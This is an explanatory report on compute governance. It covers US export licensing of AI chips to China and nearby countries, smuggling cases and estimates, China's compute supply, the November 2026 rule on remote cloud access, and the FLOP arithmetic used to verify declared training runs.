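# Compute governance: restricting access to computing power and verifying how it was used

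## What compute is and the two ways of governing it

Compute governance uses rules about computing power, or "compute", to influence who builds artificial intelligence and what they do with it. Developers of large AI systems need thousands of specialised chips. Unlike software, each chip sits in a particular building and draws a measurable amount of electricity. Governments and companies can govern compute in two ways. They can restrict access by requiring permission to own or rent the chips, and they can verify use by checking claims about what the chips computed.

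The United States has restricted access to computing power since October 2022, when it barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. Verification has much less of a track record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the methods nascent and lists a lot of engineering work that remains.

### Who holds the machines

An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations used to train and run AI systems. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally developed to draw images. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, is the usual standard of comparison. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance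 of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Companies such as Dell and Super Micro then build the chips into servers, often with eight chips in each.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders or from one of many small resellers around the world. Whoever ships the goods across a border is the exporter. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, regulates exporters of controlled chips.

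A cluster is a group of servers connected by fast networking so that their chips can work on one job. A data centre is a building that holds one or more clusters. Some AI developers, including Google and Meta, own their clusters. Sastry and colleagues reported in early 2024 that most developers rented from a cloud provider, which outside China was usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Renting is the usual form of remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the power of chips in another company's data centre without moving the hardware.

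The parties that can restrict computing power are different from the party that knows how it was used. A designer can change what a chip is able to do, a manufacturer can decline an order, and an exporter can refuse a shipment. A cloud provider can cut a customer off at once because it holds the chips and can disconnect them from the network. But according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, the provider knows little about the customer's work beyond the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the volume of internet traffic. The developer knows exactly what the chips computed, but its account is the one that needs to be verified.

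### Training and inference

Training produces a model. The developer passes data through a neural network and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Later fine-tuning is also training because it changes the weights. Inference runs the finished model. When a user sends a question, the chips use the weights to calculate an answer without changing them.

One large training run occupies thousands of chips for months. One copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, but there are a great many copies. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference (running trained models) used 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. Both figures are old and self-reported.

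For governance, the difference in scale per job matters more than the shares. A rule that covers every large cluster covers nearly everyone who can train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), but it misses many who can run one, since a copied or stolen model works on a far smaller machine. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for regulating development as well as deployment on this point. Counting chips also doesn't show which job they are doing, because an H100 can do either.

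### Capacity and total calculation

Compute has two measures that are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are similar. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a total in FLOP measures how much calculation a job took. FLOP per second is a rate, and it measures a machine's capacity. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a total suits a threshold for training runs, and a rate suits a cap on the capacity a cloud provider may offer a customer at any one time.

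Export rules restrict chips by capacity, since nobody knows at the time of sale what a chip will calculate. The US scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as peak operations per second, in trillions, times bit length, the number of binary digits used for each number. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by bit length is meant to keep the score the same. In that 2025 document, a chip enters the top controlled class at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 if its performance per unit of area is high enough. TPP can also measure whole data centres. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access sets its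 threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

To get from capacity to a total, multiply:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Take 1,000 H100s that train one model for 30 days. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a German university computing service, lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with a note that halves it. The headline figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. Without the shortcut the peak is 989.5 trillion. Thirty days come to 2,592,000 seconds. No cluster holds its peak for a month, because chips wait for memory, for one another and for repairs, so assume that these reach 40 per cent of it:

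1,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The same 1,000 chips would need 292 days to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need 29. So a limit on capacity slows a large run without forbidding it, while a limit on total calculation allows a very large cluster as long as each run stays under the limit.

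The 40 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation. Anyone can count chips and look up their peak speed, and a provider's bills record the hours. The share of the peak depends on how well the developer's software runs, and any error in it changes the total proportionally. At 30 per cent the month's work is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 50 per cent it is 1.3 × 10²⁴. Where a cloud provider cannot measure the share, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it assume a default or infer the share from power draw. An auditor also has to know the number format, since training in 8-bit numbers could double the FLOP from the same chips in the same month. Copying the headline peak from the specification page would introduce a separate error of a factor of two.

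### The case that compute is governable

The usual argument for governing compute comes from Sastry and colleagues. They write that compute matters because developers have reliably made better models by using more of it. The amount used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. They also argue that compute is feasible to govern because it has four properties that data, algorithms and skilled people mostly lack.

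Detectability comes from size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building, a grid connection and permits. Excludability means that an owner can keep others off a chip, and that a chip busy with one job is not available for another. Neither is true of a published algorithm, and Sastry and colleagues note that the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. They call compute quantifiable because chips can be counted and have a known speed, whereas talent has no good unit of measurement. The last property is concentrated supply. One manufacturer dominates, one company makes its key machines, and one designer then held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, so a government has few companies to monitor.

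This argument supports access restrictions well, but it supports verification less than people tend to assume. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, as the same paper acknowledges, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers, not AI clusters. Compute is easiest to quantify as capacity. Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that measures of the total compute that went into a particular model are not yet fully standardised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the EU's rules, the UK's voluntary scheme and a US executive order that the next administration revoked in January 2025, and finds that all three relied on companies to report their own compute figures.

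Below a certain amount, compute is also the wrong thing to monitor. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train. The 1,000 chips in the example above could do that much computation in under three days. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Better algorithms make this problem worse because they lower the compute that any given ability requires.

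### Permission beforehand, checking afterwards

Access restrictions determine in advance who may have computing power, while verification checks claims about how it was used. Either can be used without the other. Suppose a company abroad needs an export licence to buy 1,000 H100s, gets one, and never hears from the licensing office again. The office has restricted access, but it knows only who bought the chips, not what they computed. Now suppose anyone can buy the chips, but the company has promised another government that it will train no model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and it opens its records to that government's inspectors. The inspectors may catch a broken promise, but nobody could have blocked the purchase.

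A conditional licence combines restricting access with verifying use. Suppose the company gets its chips on condition that no training run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP. Its machines can pass that figure in about a month, so limiting the number of chips does not enforce the condition, and someone has to check how they are used. Verification only detects violations, so enforcement also needs a penalty, such as withdrawing the licence or holding back the next shipment. Baker and colleagues compare verification to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and leaves it to states to act on what it finds.

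Such conditions are currently being proposed. Avellar and Grunewald discuss limiting the FLOP that foreign cloud providers may supply to non-US customers, as a condition of getting any American chips. Baker and colleagues go further and suggest that checks on use could replace some country-wide bans, which affect harmless buyers as well as military ones. Today's customs officers can more or less enforce a ban, but checks on use would depend on inspection methods that Baker and colleagues describe as not ready.

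The two approaches also act at different times. Refusing a licence keeps new chips out of a data centre but doesn't affect the chips already running there, unless the rule also covers installed machines. Verification can cover installed machines from the start, but it detects a breach only after some of the forbidden work has happened.

### Whether a declaration is true and whether it is complete

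Verification begins when an operator declares which chips it has and how it used them. The verifier, which might be a regulator, another state or an independent body, must then establish that the declaration is true and complete.

Suppose the company with 1,000 H100s reports one training run for June, of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The verifier can test whether that run took place as described, for instance by re-execution, which means running part of the job again and comparing results. But even if the whole report is accurate, by the earlier calculation the chips could have done about twice as much that month. Re-running the declared job can't show whether the chips stood idle half the time, ran at 20 per cent of their peak instead of 40, or trained a second model that the company didn't report.

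An incomplete declaration can omit hours on a cluster that the verifier knows about, or it can omit a whole cluster. Evidence for detecting one kind of omission is useless for detecting the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the operator must later match its declared jobs to that record. This could help detect undeclared work at a known site. Hidden clusters are outside the paper's scope, since verifiers must know where a data centre is to install the recorder.

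An operator may submit a true and complete declaration of a forbidden run and hope that nobody reads it closely. Catching this requires comparing the declaration with the rule, which is easy when the rule is a number of FLOP and hard when it concerns what a model can do.

An operator who means to cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a verification scheme roughly as strong as its weakest part, though they allow that small violations along several routes could add up. If inspectors would catch nine in ten false reports but only one in five hidden clusters, the scheme has about a one-in-five chance of catching a deliberate cheat.

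## Restricting who can obtain AI chips

The US export licence is the main working example of an access restriction. It permits one seller to send a stated number of chips to a named buyer, and selling without a licence can bring criminal charges.

### How a chip licence works

A server builder in California that wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a cloud company in Malaysia must first classify the chip. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) describes category 3A090.a, for the most powerful data-centre chips, and 3A090.b, for weaker ones that can still train large AI systems. An H100 falls in the top category because its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, far above the 4,800 threshold.

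Four chips, each with a quarter of the H100's area and speed, would score about 3,950 each and fall below the TPP threshold. So the rules also use performance density, which is the TPP score divided by the chip's area. The four small chips would have the same performance density as the H100 and would therefore still be controlled. BIS added this test in October 2023 to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

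The 2023 rule required licences to export chips to China and more than 40 other countries, but not to Malaysia. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS extended the requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026 because it considers the risk of diversion from these countries unacceptable.

The buyer's ownership alone can trigger a licence requirement. If the Malaysian company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, the seller needs a licence wherever the chips are going. Without this rule, Chinese firms could buy through foreign subsidiaries. The rule has applied since November 2023, but BIS issued guidance in May 2026 to clarify it (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*). The planned use can also trigger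 a licence requirement, for instance when the seller knows that the chips will serve a military purpose or go to a data centre that rents more than a small cluster to Chinese companies.

BIS and other agencies then judge the application, usually starting from a presumption of approval or denial. A presumption of approval means that they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it, and a presumption of denial means the reverse. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. BIS can also return an application without deciding it. It did this when ByteDance and Alibaba asked for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centres in South-East Asia, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

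The office that makes these decisions is understaffed. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, citing Bloomberg, puts staff turnover at 20 per cent and says approvals take months. The official in charge, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, insists on examining nearly every application himself.

### From the 2022 controls to the January 2026 rule

The October 2022 rule defined a controlled chip by its arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China for a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. The chips already delivered stayed in use, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later disclosed that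 it had used 2.788 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. Memory speed matters more for inference than for training, so the H20 was weak for training models but good for serving them. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. In both cases, Nvidia designed a product to fit the specific limits in the rule.

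In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes it as a licensing framework that sorted all countries into three tiers. The rule also put controls on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration never enforced it. In May 2025 BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026, with the rule on remote access.

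The United States then loosened its policy towards China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 TPP and move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from their memory. The second limit applies to memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 useful.

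The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. That is odd if the aim is to keep the chips where the United States has influence, since it has more influence in Malaysia than in China.

### Which conditions concern access and which concern use

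An applicant for the new treatment has to certify nine things, which the table condenses.

| Condition | What it governs | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the product to China and Macau stay within 50 per cent of US sales, measured in TPP | Access: how much | Exporter |
| Exports do not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them | Access: who comes first | Exporter |
| A US laboratory tests a sample from every shipment | Access: which chips | Independent laboratory |
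| The buyer checks its customers, secures its site and lists remote users from China and seven other places | Access: who | Buyer, through the exporter |
| No military, weapons or military-intelligence use | Use | Exporter |
| No transfer of model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users | Results of use | Buyer, through the exporter |

The volume cap depends on how many units of a chip American customers have bought since its launch, not on what a given amount of computing could do. If US customers have bought a million H200s, China is allowed up to half a million, and that limit rises as Americans buy more.

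The laboratory is the only certifier with no stake in the sale. It must confirm, before the chips leave the country, that they are no more powerful than the application states. For the conditions on use, BIS relies on statements by the exporter and the buyer. It says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule gives it no standing right to inspect what the chips are doing. None of the conditions limits the size of a training run or requires anyone to report one.

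The exporter must file the chip's specifications, its US shipment figures, a description of the buyer's customer checks and physical security, and the list of remote users. Exporters keep such records for five years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since published some of the results. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that Tencent got permission for 150,000, and Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested. The Pentagon lists both companies as linked to the Chinese military, though Alibaba was off the list when its approval came through.

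Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had been cleared by May but had received no chips, and that in July Kessler described the shipments as very few. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then halted shipments, including approved ones. Such a gap is normal. In 2021 the Commerce Department said that companies use around half of all export licences, which generally last four years, according to Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*.

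### What prosecutors and researchers have found about smuggling

Licences only restrict buyers who apply for them. The US Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases (GZERO Media, *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, 2026). In December 2025 the department announced charges over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and the owner of a Houston company had already pleaded guilty (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*).

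In a larger case, prosecutors accuse the co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian server builder, of smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which he denies, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. GZERO Media reports that Super Micro employees allegedly routed $510 million of servers to China, so the two figures apparently cover different goods. In August 2026 Taiwan charged a group over 74 servers worth about $40 million.

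The biggest allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It arranged to redirect nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 and 2025, according to records seen by The Wall Street Journal and cited in The Week's *Lutnick feels the heat over Nvidia scandal*. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules. US authorities have opened a criminal investigation but have not filed charges.

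Court cases are a poor measure of total smuggling because their number depends on how hard officials look. Four anonymous sources told CBS News that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into Nvidia chips stalled in 2025 after interference from Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Lutnick's spokesman calls the allegation completely false. Nvidia's controls were also weak. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance, and that more than $800 million of technology with Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed after Nvidia put the company on its block list. Nvidia has since promised to add compliance staff and to provide a tool that checks where its chips are at some foreign data centres.

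Researchers have tried to estimate how much smuggling never reaches the courts. The Washington think tank CNAS produced a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025, using thousands of random combinations of plausible inputs, and got a median equivalent to 312,000 smuggled H100s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the narrowest range. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI computing, added up diverted or missing chips from indictments and investigative reporting and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90 per cent confidence, with a median of 660,000. The bottom of the range is therefore close to the count of known cases, many of which are still allegations. The median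 depends on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

### How much computing power China has

To judge whether its licences work, a government needs to know how much compute its rival has. In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates by colleagues who say they didn't compare numbers until both had finished.

One author estimated supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign capacity used over the network. That is about 14 per cent of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for leading chip designers worldwide. The figure for legal imports, around 460,000, is the most certain because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

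The other author started from demand. ChinaTalk estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. If working inference chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, that takes 431,000 of them. Training adds a pool of about 128,000. The author then assumed that only 20 per cent of the whole national stock is in operation at any moment:

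(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match with the supply estimate is less impressive than it looks. The author gives a range of 10 to 30 per cent for the last assumption, which would put the answer between 1.9 and 5.6 million. He concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Later estimates are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. In November ChinaTalk estimated in a revised model that China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in large clusters abroad and that rented chips make up roughly a fifth of its supply, which implies a total near 6 million. Some of the increase since April is real growth, but nobody can say how much.

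A single total in H100-equivalents also understates how many users China can serve, because the unit ignores memory. The 1.5 million H20s count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving models.

### Sixteen times the compute and a lead of six and a half months

IFP also estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute for training as China, while the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that this lag is the time it takes China's best models to match American models' earlier scores across dozens of tests. A separate index from Epoch AI shows a similar average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

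IFP attributes the small gap to distillation, which CNAS (2026) defines as prompting one model and using its answers to train another. Developers often do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when a company copies a competitor's abilities without permission. The copier still needs chips, but it skips much of the costly experimentation that produced the original.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. The 13-month figure is the weak point of the calculation because it describes a world without distillation, which nobody has observed. Chan argues in written testimony to a House committee that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published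 real innovations of their own. If he is right, stopping distillation would widen the gap by less than IFP's figures suggest.

### Does denying chips work?

Supporters of the controls say that China's developers are short of chips and can't make enough of them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, writes that a shortage of compute is what holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they stay close to American ones through loopholes and distillation. It thinks that stopping both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it would gain commercially from the policy.

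The evidence on production supports them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's chips are better and its production is growing faster. Feith cites IFP estimates that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

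Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the policy is counterproductive. "Shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said, as quoted in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). In his view, Chinese companies that buy American chips come to depend on American technology, and a ban gives up that leverage and pushes Chinese designers to improve. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, a market Huang values at $50 billion.

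He has also argued that it is too late to deny China chips, because it already makes plenty of its own and has the cheap energy to run more of them together. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers that his figure of 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips includes those in cars and washing machines, which can't train a frontier model. His argument about dependence is harder to dismiss, but Beijing also decides what its companies may buy. It didn't allow H200 sales until mid-2026, months after Washington had. Because Beijing rations American chips to protect its own industry, it probably won't let its companies become very dependent on them.

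Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a case against the controls that doesn't depend on selling more chips. It accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but objects that smuggling undermines enforcement and that developers adapt, as DeepSeek did by making its software more efficient. It adds that Washington's reversals leave allies unable to plan and give them reason to rely less on American technology. It proposes combining compute thresholds, limits on who can query advanced models, and checks on cloud customers, so that an evader has to get past all three.

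Much of this dispute arises because some people measure China's chip supply and others measure the progress of its AI models. The controls have very probably left China with far fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have bought, since its companies applied for 3.4 million in six months and still pay smugglers. It is much less certain how far the shortage has delayed China's models, because distillation, better algorithms and rented chips have all partly compensated for it.

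The answer also depends on the purpose of the delay. Under the Council on Foreign Relations' assumptions, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's falls by more than half, even though the number of chips Huawei makes grows fivefold. The falling share matters if the aim is to stay ahead, but the growing number matters more if the aim is to keep a rival from ever training a model of some dangerous size. Export licences can only postpone that training.

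### What a licence record contains

Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips. The published record gives the buyer and the quantity, but not the model of chip or how many arrived. If all of them were H200s and reached 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 30 days, or 15 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The licence file would be identical if the chips were used to run a chatbot for the month instead.

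## Restricting who can rent compute

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could rent one abroad. US export law governs the movement of goods, software and technology, and a rented chip stays where it is. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale says the cloud industry widely cites this guidance.

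An October 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but left unclear whether this covered a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese renter. According to the National Law Review (2026), demand then moved to China's neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of American AI chips as companies built data centres there to sell computing power into China.

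The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this route. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. In the announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to have a rule at all. ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

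### What the November 2026 rule covers

An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. None of the usual licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

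A data centre can fall under the rule even if its customer has no Chinese owner. Suppose a Japanese start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand to train a model for a Chinese retailer. According to Holland & Knight, BIS treats that as computing power provided "for" the retailer. The same applies if the start-up only supplies the retailer with a model.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so providers cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between sites that operate as one. BIS defines linked data centers by a network that lets separate sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", as quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026). A provider with 500 H100s in Thailand and 500 in Japan would exceed the threshold if it pooled them for a Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule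 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale describes it as a total across all the covered companies at a data centre, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the amount that goes to one company. BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its explanation. If the threshold applies per company, ten unrelated Chinese customers could each rent 700 H100s at the same site without a licence.

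The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre later takes on covered customers and passes the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even one that had no part in importing the chips. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

### Rentals inside the United States and the authority for the rule

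The new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It does not cover renting chips in an American data centre, as the National Law Review points out, because those chips have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this rule, while renting 1,000 from the same provider in Thailand would require a licence. The US government has more legal power over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Thailand, but the rule does not require the Virginia operator to check its customers or report them.

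This gap exists because BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the government power over exports and transfers. BIS attaches conditions to new shipments of chips as it already does to goods for military use. Installed chips are harder to bring under the Act because nothing crosses a border when their operator signs a Chinese customer. BIS therefore treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)".

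WilmerHale questions whether the Act gives BIS this power. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. Congress has not passed it. A company challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had the power.

BIS also maintains that its 2023 control already covered some rentals. It says chips are exported "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power. At a site with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese customer with 600 of them would fall under the 2023 control but stay below the new threshold. A customer with 2,000 at a site with 10,000 would exceed the new threshold but not fall under the 2023 control, because it would be using only a fifth of the site. BIS wants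 companies that broke the 2023 control, as the agency now interprets it, to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable, which seems fair given the earlier guidance that selling computing capacity was not an export.

### What exporters must find out about a data centre's customers

Suppose a server builder in California wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a cloud company in Japan, a country it can normally ship to without a licence. The server builder must now obtain information about the cloud company's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the cloud company's customers. It must be able to show this information to BIS. According to National Law Review, it must also tell the cloud company that later renting more than the threshold amount to covered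 companies would require a licence.

The ownership check is broader than the licence test, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. For example, a Chinese group could sell part of a subsidiary and move the subsidiary's headquarters to Singapore but keep control through voting rights or contracts, which an exporter that checked only registered addresses would miss.

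The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, which could encourage it not to ask. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS goes further by presuming that the exporter knows of a prohibited use if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers. The exporter then has to resolve the doubt before it ships.

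This presumption discourages data centres from withholding answers, because those that do may lose their supply of chips, but it is less effective against false answers. A dishonest data centre could provide a customer list that looks complete and plausible, which the exporter would then have as evidence that it did not know. The exporter also wants the sale, so it has little commercial reason to investigate the list.

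Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company accused of redirecting Nvidia chips to China, illustrates the problem. Its headquarters are outside the covered countries, and under the new rule it would describe its own customers to the exporter. If the allegations are true, which Megaspeed denies, the exporter would have little reason to trust that description. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted companies. Listing a company restricts sales to it whatever it says about its customers, but the government first has to find evidence against it.

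BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. That gives governments such as Singapore's a reason to investigate local cloud companies, which they can do more easily than a server builder in California can.

### The threshold in chips and in FLOP

A data centre passes the threshold once it has 758 H100s. The National Law Review puts the equivalent at 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give for large clusters, 758 H100s use a little under one megawatt, excluding cooling.

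This threshold is low by earlier American standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this threshold. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, more than ten times the power that 758 H100s need.

As a limit on training, it is less strict. If 758 H100s reach 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, then in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) they perform:

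758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A data centre one chip below the American threshold performs about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just short of the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would pass the EU threshold after about 386 days. A data centre can therefore stay below the American threshold and still give a customer who is willing to wait enough computing power to train a large model.

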